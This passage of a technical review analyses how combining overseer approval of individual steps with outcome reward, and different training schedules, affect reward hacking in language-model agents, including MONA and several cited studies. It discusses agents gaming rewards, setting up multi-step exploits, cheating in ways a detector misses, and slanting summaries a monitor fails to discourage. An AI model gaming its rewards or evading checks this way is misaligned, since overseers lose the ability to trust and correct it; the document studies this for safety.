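| rePIRL | Expert solutions, plus the agent's own answers sorted by correctness |
| PRIME | Whether each final answer was correct |
| iStar | Which of two episodes had the better outcome |

PRIME shows how completely step scores can contain the outcome. The score for token $y_t$ is

$$r_\phi(y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

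where $\pi_\phi$ is the scoring model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ is 0.05. Cui and colleagues train the scoring model so that the sum of these scores predicts whether the final answer is correct. If the prediction is accurate, the sum equals the log-odds of success. An approach that passes the check 60% of the time would have a total of about 0.4, and one that passes 95% of the time would have about 2.9.

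If the second approach is an exploit, the step scores would still favour it by about 2.5 even without the explicit outcome reward. Lowering $\beta$ would not necessarily reduce this gap, because the scoring model can compensate by learning larger differences from the reference model. This calculation assumes a perfectly trained scoring model, and real scores would be less extreme.

Wu and colleagues make a related criticism of PRIME. They argue that its formula is valid as both a step score and an outcome score only under strong assumptions. They also argue that when the labels only mark final answers as right or wrong, the formula distributes the outcome reward across the steps without adding separate information about them.

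iStar, the method for tool-using agents described earlier, has the same property. In it, Liu and colleagues show that their training objective models the probability that episode 1 has a better outcome than episode 2 as

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t r(a_t^1)-\sum_t r(a_t^2)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a difference in total score into a probability. The comparisons only judge whole episodes, so the scoring model has to work out for itself how to divide the credit.

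The step scores in *rePIRL* draw on both expert solutions and correctness labels. The expert solutions provide information about good reasoning that the outcome check lacks, but Wu and colleagues also treated the agent's correct answers as expert examples and used only its wrong answers as negative ones. They then froze the finished scoring model and used it to train a new policy without any outcome reward, and the policy did about as well as one trained on correct answers. This is a good result for the scoring model, but for MONA's purposes it does not test an outcome weight of zero, because correctness labels had already shaped the scores. The new policy also needed an extra penalty for badly formatted answers, which Wu and colleagues added to reduce reward hacking.

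Cui and colleagues found that PRIME works best if training keeps updating the scoring model. A fixed scorer becomes easier to exploit as the agent's answers drift from those the scorer was trained on. In mathematics, where the answer check is usually right, the updates correct the scorer's mistakes. If the agent could cheat the check, the same updates would train the scorer to reward the steps that lead to cheating.

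### Code and tool use

Code and tool use are closer to the tasks in which an outcome exploit might take several steps. Here too, researchers worry mostly about the step scores. *ReCode* (2025) warns that adding a learned reasoning score to code test results invites reward hacking, so it counts the reasoning score only when the program passes. *Reward-SQL* (2025) rewards each step in building a database query, so that training does not depend only on whether the final query runs successfully. The $\lambda$ in its objective is the coefficient of a KL penalty, not an outcome weight.

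*BoT-GRPO* (2026) states the constant-weight mixture most plainly. Token $t$ of response $k$ gets the reward

$$r_t^{(k)}=w_gG_k+w_sS_t^{(k)}$$

where $G_k$ scores the whole response and $S_t^{(k)}$ scores the part that contains the token. If each token keeps only its own reward, this is update mixing with an outcome weight of $w_g/w_s$. If the training system also adds up the rewards of later tokens, $G_k$ counts once for every remaining token, and its real weight depends on the length of the response.

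In its maths experiments, *BoT-GRPO* scores every step after a mistake as zero, to avoid rewarding a solution built on faulty reasoning. This makes sense for a proof, but the model can then lose many later rewards because of one early mistake. Cui and colleagues point out that a wrong step can be useful if it rules out an approach. An overseer might approve such a step if they judged its usefulness rather than only its correctness.

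The main experiments in *BoT-GRPO* train a model to write web interfaces, a task with no answer key. The rewards come from automatic analysis of the code and from AI judges. One judge receives the user's request and a picture of the finished page, but not the code, which keeps its score independent of the judges that read the code. However, that judge could give a good score to a page whose buttons do nothing. In such a task, a developer can't assume that raising the weight on the overall score will make the model more honest.

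Verma first trained his search agent on the sum of five rewards, which the agent exploited, so he made the rewards other than the answer score depend on a correct answer. But in one comparison, training on the answer score alone collapsed, while training on several rewards did not. Without rewards for good behaviour, the agent also made far too many tool calls. These are one practitioner's results on a small budget, but they suggest that neither the answer score nor the behaviour rewards are dependable once the agent acts over several turns.

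### When the model can influence the outcome check

The studies of mathematics and the worry behind MONA fit into the same calculation. Suppose a hollow answer earns $u$ more step score than honest work but gives up $v$ of outcome reward. Honest work scores higher when $\lambda v>u$. If the same task also has an outcome exploit, honest work beats it only below the break-even weight, $\Delta/g$. To avoid both, the outcome weight has to satisfy

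$$\frac{u}{v}<\lambda<\frac{\Delta}{g}$$

With invented values of $u=0.03$, $v=0.6$, $\Delta=0.05$ and $g=0.5$, any weight between 0.05 and 0.1 works. If $\Delta$, the overseer's preference for honest work, falls to 0.02, the upper limit drops to 0.04, which is below the lower limit, so no weight works. Summing credit across steps can have the same effect. If a model can pad its answer with ten hollow steps that each earn an extra 0.03, the lower limit rises to 0.5, above the original upper limit of 0.1.

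Most of the maths studies test only the lower limit on the outcome weight. The correct answer is fixed before training begins and the model cannot change it, so cheating on the step scores loses outcome reward. There is usually no way to exploit the outcome reward in these tasks, so nothing sets an upper limit and raising the weight looks safe. In *MONA*'s coding task, by contrast, a higher weight makes writing trivial tests more attractive.

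The word "step" also means different things in MONA and in research on process reward models. A process reward model may score many lines of a maths solution, but under MONA's definition the whole solution is one step if the model gets no feedback while writing it. MONA would therefore not restrict how the early lines affect the later ones. So even a perfect sweep of reward weights on such problems would not test whether outcome reward teaches an agent to prepare an exploit in one step and complete it in another.

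A fixed answer key also checks only what it covers. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained models on multiple-choice medical questions and wanted them to reason before answering. Earlier work had found that models rewarded for the right letter skipped the reasoning and put the answer in its place, or wrote their reasoning outside the section set aside for it. Their reward is

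$$R=w_bR_{\text{binary}}-w_aP_{\text{answer}}-w_sP_{\text{structural}}$$

The first term mainly rewards a correct answer, and the other two penalise these shortcuts. The system detects a missing argument by comparing the reasoning section with phrases such as "the correct answer is", and applies a penalty if their meanings are too similar. Tarek and Beheshti report less reward hacking and good accuracy.

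The penalties help with shortcuts that somebody had already noticed, but a correct letter still earns the main reward regardless of the quality of the reasoning. A model could probably escape the penalty by surrounding its answer with medical-sounding filler, because a long section would resemble the listed phrases less than a bare answer does. The outcome reward would then reinforce the filler too.

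## Schedules and alternation between approval and outcome training

A developer can change the relative weight of step approval and outcome reward during training. Step scores can guide an agent while it still performs poorly and then fade out, or an overseer can take over after a stage of outcome training and try to correct what the agent learned. The first schedule, which ends with outcome reward alone, is the best documented.

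### A video-editing agent

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model that handles images and text, to edit film trailers. They made 716 training tasks from 43 films and 81 evaluation tasks from six others. In Content Selection, the agent picks shots from a pool. In Narrative Sequencing, it puts shuffled shots in order, and in Rough Cut it decides where each shot starts and ends. In Fine Cut, the longest task, it adds dialogue, music and transitions and renders the result.

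The outcome reward for the first two task types compares the agent's answer with the released trailer. Fine Cut has no such check, so its reward comes entirely from an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rough Cut combines both methods.

A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each turn +1 for useful new information or real progress, 0 for routine work, and −1 for an error or a proven repetition. The training system averaged three such scores. The model's input included the result of each action and, because it received turns in batches of ten, could also include some later turns. Its scores therefore reward visible progress rather than the expected usefulness that approval under MONA would reward.

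Turn $t$ of attempt $i$ received the advantage

$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{out}}+w\,A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

where the first term compares the attempt's outcome with those of other attempts at the same task, and the second compares the turn's score with their scores at the same turn number. Both are standardised before $w$ applies. This is update mixing with an outcome weight of $1/w$.

Zhao and colleagues trained one agent on outcome reward alone and one with $w$ fixed at 0.5, for 50 updates each. A third kept $w$ at 0.5 until update 20, after which it followed

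$$w=0.5\left(1-\frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3$$

where $u$ is the number of the update, and stayed at zero from update 30. The outcome weight was therefore 2 for the first 20 updates, 2.7 at update 21 and 16 at update 25, and from update 30 only the outcome counted. The table shows average evaluation scores over four attempts at each task:

| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | All tasks |
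|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Decayed process weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

With a fixed weight, the agent did worse than the outcome-only agent on every task type except Fine Cut. In Content Selection, it scored below the untrained model and barely above the 0.478 an agent would get by selecting every shot. After update 30, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. It had learned to keep inspecting footage and calling tools, and 44.1% of its attempts ran out of budget, compared with 0.3% for the outcome-only agent.

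The scoring rules may explain this, although Zhao and colleagues did not test that explanation. Suppose that at turn 30, seven of eight attempts inspect something new and score +1, while the eighth writes its answer to a file and scores 0 because the judge rates this as routine. After standardisation and weighting, the eighth attempt loses about 1.24 for that turn and each of the others gains about 0.18, so the agent is penalised for finishing while the other attempts are still inspecting.

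This exploit needs no setup step, since each extra inspection earns its own score. The outcome weight needed to control a step-score exploit also varies greatly between tasks. A weight of about 0.1 was enough to stop Cheng and colleagues' model from replying "Thank you", but here a weight of 2 was too low. The two systems scale their rewards differently, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

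Decaying the process weight reduced the share of attempts that ran out of budget to 6.2%. The average over the three shorter task types was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome reward alone, and that small lead came entirely from Narrative Sequencing. Fine Cut improved much more, from 0.201 to 0.293, and accounted for nearly nine tenths of the overall gain. This may be because Fine Cut's long attempts mix good and bad turns, which outcome reward alone treats identically.

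The decayed run started from the fixed run's checkpoint at update 20, so the comparison between the two is fairly clean. But Zhao and colleagues trained each scheme only once, and they chose when to start the decay after seeing the fixed run go wrong. The process weight in the decayed run averaged only about 0.22, and they did not test a constant weight of that size, so the improvement could come partly from using less process reward overall rather than from the decay itself.

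The end of this schedule doesn't suit a cautious overseer, because the last 21 updates use outcome reward alone. That puts the outcome weight above the break-even weight of any exploit with a finite approval margin. The study didn't plant an outcome exploit, and it used the same scoring system for training and evaluation. If the agent had learned to get higher scores from the Fine Cut judge without making better trailers, the table would show this as progress.

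### Other decay schedules

How quickly to remove step scores seems to depend on the task. In the video-editing study, they stayed too long. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) trains a model to answer questions using retrieved documents and gradually lowers the weight on rewards for the model's reasoning. Of the schedules it compares, linear decay did worst, with exact-match accuracy 2.35 points lower on average. The paper suggests that linear decay removed the reasoning rewards too early.

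*Self-Credit* (2026) instead fades a credit penalty for repeatedly failed searches during training, so that its search agent first learns stable search habits and then has more freedom to explore. That freedom is useful if the outcome check is sound, but otherwise it gives the agent more room to look for an exploit as the step-level penalty weakens.

*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), a robotics paper, compares an instant switch between two rewards with linear and cosine-shaped transitions. It predicts that an instant switch could destabilise the policy, but that the risk is lower when the first reward is part of the second, because both then push in partly the same direction. But approval and outcome reward push in opposite directions at a setup step that the overseer dislikes, so a gradual transition might keep training stable without making the final policy any safer.

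### Separate stages

*Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) has the cleanest switch from step rewards to outcome reward. In the first stage, a model earns rewards for filling in missing parts of mathematical solutions or putting shuffled steps back in order. The second stage rewards only correct final answers. The first stage teaches the structure of good reasoning, but no overseer judges the model's own steps, so the paper doesn't test approval followed by outcome training.

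Larger training pipelines also differ in where they put rewards based on judgment. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are expected to prefer. It then trains on instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering, using rewards that a program can check. According to the paper, RLHF comes first because it makes answers less wordy and repetitive, which leaves more of the limited response length for reasoning.

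*Rufus-Air* (2026) starts with mathematical reasoning and coding, whose rewards are hardest to exploit, and puts RLHF last. It generally leaves more exploitable rewards for later to reduce the time spent optimising them. But if each reward applies only in its own stage, moving a stage changes which training follows it but not how long its reward applies. *Rufus-Air* also warns that its order does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage changes the same parameters.

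In both pipelines, human-preference scores are the easiest rewards to exploit, and the answer checks are comparatively reliable. MONA is meant for the opposite case, where the agent can influence the outcome check. Applying *Rufus-Air*'s rule there would put outcome training last, with no later stage to remove any exploit the agent learned. Neither pipeline uses step approval in MONA's sense, so their results don't show which order is safer.

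*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) concludes that no order of training stages is best for every model, because the stages interfere with one another in ways that depend on what the model already does. It uses distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs, to recover lost performance. Distillation could undo a late approval stage, because if the teacher were a checkpoint from the end of outcome training, the model might relearn the exploit along with the lost skills.

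A direct comparison of orders comes from *SWE-Ladder* (2026), which teaches a 4-billion-parameter model to locate a software bug, reproduce it and fix it. The model learns from a version of itself that has extra information. Every ordered schedule spent 30 training iterations on locating bugs and 20 on each of the other skills:

| Order | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Locate, reproduce, fix | 16.4% |
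| Reproduce, locate, fix | 12.6% |
| Fix, reproduce, locate | 11.4% |
| All three together | 12.4% |

The first two orders end with the same stage, but their results differ by nearly four percentage points, so the last stage alone doesn't determine what a model learns. This is evidence about how skills build on one another, and none of the stages rewards an exploit.

A test of approval and outcome training could borrow its design from *Jais 3* (2026), which compares training five skills in sequence with mixing them in every batch. Both versions start from the same checkpoint and get 800 updates, with the amount of data for each skill matched to within 1%. The sequential version is also evaluated at the end of each stage and at eight points within stages. Similar measurements would show whether a model that looks honest at the end had used an exploit earlier in training.

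### When outcome training comes last

The earlier model of an exploit with a setup step and a finishing step can show how order matters. As before, let $p$ be the probability of the setup step and $q$ the probability that the agent then finishes the exploit. In a stage with outcome reward alone, at a weight of 1,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=qg,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=pg$$

and in a stage with approval alone,

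$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-\Delta,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=0$$

The last equation assumes that the overseer is neutral about the finishing step. All the numbers that follow are calculated from this model with $\Delta=0.05$ and $g=0.5$, not measured.

Both probabilities can only rise during outcome training. An agent that starts with $p$ at 5% and $q$ at 20% needs 19 units of outcome training before it takes the setup step half the time. If 60 units of approval training come first, it needs 46 units of outcome training. Approval training delays the exploit, but a long enough outcome stage would still teach it. Ending the outcome stage early might avoid this, but the developer would have to know when to stop.

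### When approval comes last

A final approval stage can remove an exploit if the overseer prefers the honest step to the step that sets up the exploit. If the overseer is indifferent, the agent has no incentive to change, so the exploit stays roughly as common as it was after the outcome stage. If the overseer prefers the setup step, the exploit becomes more common.

The best evidence that approval can undo an exploit is the gridworld run that used MONA to retrain an agent that always cheated. But that run used perfect approval, and Farquhar and colleagues have not shown that a language model's approval would also undo an exploit. In the loan task, approval based on a frozen model's decisions taught the exploit, so a final stage with that kind of approval could reinforce it.

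Removing an exploit can also take much longer than teaching it. Once the agent always finishes, each unit of outcome training at a weight of 1 raises the log-odds of the setup step by $g$, and each unit of approval training lowers them by $\Delta$. Undoing one unit of outcome training takes $g/\Delta$ units of approval training, which is 10 in the invented example. For the loan task, the rough estimates of a gain $g$ of 0.6 and a margin $\Delta$ of at most 0.002 give at least 300 units.

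A developer could accidentally make the exploit even more durable by using the model from the end of the outcome stage as the reference for the KL penalty, which would then pull the agent back towards the exploit. Suppose this model favours the exploit over honest work by 10,000 to 1, and the penalty coefficient is 0.01. An approval margin of 0.05 in favour of honest work would reduce those odds only to about 67 to 1, by the formula for the penalised optimum, however long the approval stage lasted. Using the model from before outcome training as the reference would avoid this.

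A penalty that covers only recognised exploits is weaker still. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), models could cheat in ways that a detector caught and in ways that it missed. Penalising the detectable cheating led them to cheat undetectably at a high rate. The experiment kept rewarding undetected cheating while applying the penalty, so it resembles a mixture of approval and outcome training more than a final approval stage. Approval alone wouldn't encourage undetected cheating, but it wouldn't remove it either.

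### When the two stages repeat

Alternating single updates approximates a constant mixture with an outcome weight of $f/(1-f)$, where $f$ is the share of outcome updates. In long blocks, order can decide the result. Take the same agent and repeat blocks of 20 units of outcome training and 80 of approval. This gives $f=0.2$ and an equivalent weight of 0.25. The constant mixture would not teach this agent the exploit, because it would need a weight of 0.30. The two block schedules behave very differently:

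| Frequency of the setup step | After one cycle | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome block first | 2.3% | 58% | 99.8% |
| Approval block first | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

When outcome training comes first, the setup step becomes common enough for the agent to practise finishing the exploit, and $q$ rises from 20% to 64% by the end of the first block. The approval block then makes the setup step rarer than it was at the start but leaves $q$ unchanged, so reward rises much faster in the next outcome block. When approval training comes first, the setup step is too rare for the agent to get that practice.

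A developer who evaluated the first schedule only after its first approval block would see cheating fall from 5% to 2.3% and might conclude that the schedule worked. The developer would find the problem by measuring at the end of the outcome blocks, when the setup step had already reached 57%, or by testing whether the agent can finish an exploit that someone else has set up.

MONA could strengthen this pattern because it keeps the outcome reward on the last step. The agent would therefore keep learning to finish during approval blocks, as long as the setup step still occurred. An overseer who gave the finishing step a low rating would weaken the pattern.

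Some experimental evidence suggests that training can suppress an exploit without removing the ability behind it. In the experiment where cheating returned quickly after training on sound tests, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* also tested whether the model recognised, in fixed examples of cheating, that the solution was wrong, that the exploitable tests would accept it, and why. The model's score stayed near 0.73 while the sound tests suppressed the cheating, which is consistent with the cheating's quick return.

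Random rewards, by contrast, lowered that score to about 0.15, close to its level in honest models, within 70 steps. This hints that a consistent reward may preserve knowledge of an exploit even after it has stopped the cheating, although training on random rewards is hardly practical. The cheating in these experiments also fits within a single answer, and the later reward came from correct tests, not from an overseer's approval. The experiments support the model's assumption about lasting skills but do not test alternation.

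### Whether a short outcome stage is enough

A short outcome stage can teach an agent a lasting exploit if the agent finds it before the stage ends and the overseer then has no preference against it. When the agent will find an exploit is hard to predict. *SimHack* (2026) measures the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts involve reward hacking. Models that cheated more before training could take much longer to reach that point than models that cheated less, and the same starting model reached it at very different times under different training recipes. A developer therefore can't infer a safe stage length from the initial cheating rate or safely copy one from another system.

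The two language-model tasks in *MONA* suggest that the answer could vary considerably between tasks. In the coding task, the blatant version of the exploit appeared only after about 500 updates, so a stage of 100 updates might have produced only slightly narrow tests. An overseer who valued thorough tests could probably correct those. The loan exploit is more worrying because even the untrained model could often complete it. A brief outcome stage might therefore teach the agent to slant its summaries, and the monitor would do almost nothing to discourage this. Nobody has run this sequence, but a developer could do so on the existing task by switching from ordinary RL to MONA partway through training.

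The effects may also go beyond the exploit that the outcome stage taught. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models that succeed at easy forms of cheating become more likely to exploit their evaluators later, sometimes in tasks they have never trained on. If this carried over to a mixed schedule, the agent in the approval stage might have stopped using the original exploit but become better at finding others. Approval would still have to discourage those exploits one step at a time, including any that flatter or mislead the overseer within a single step.
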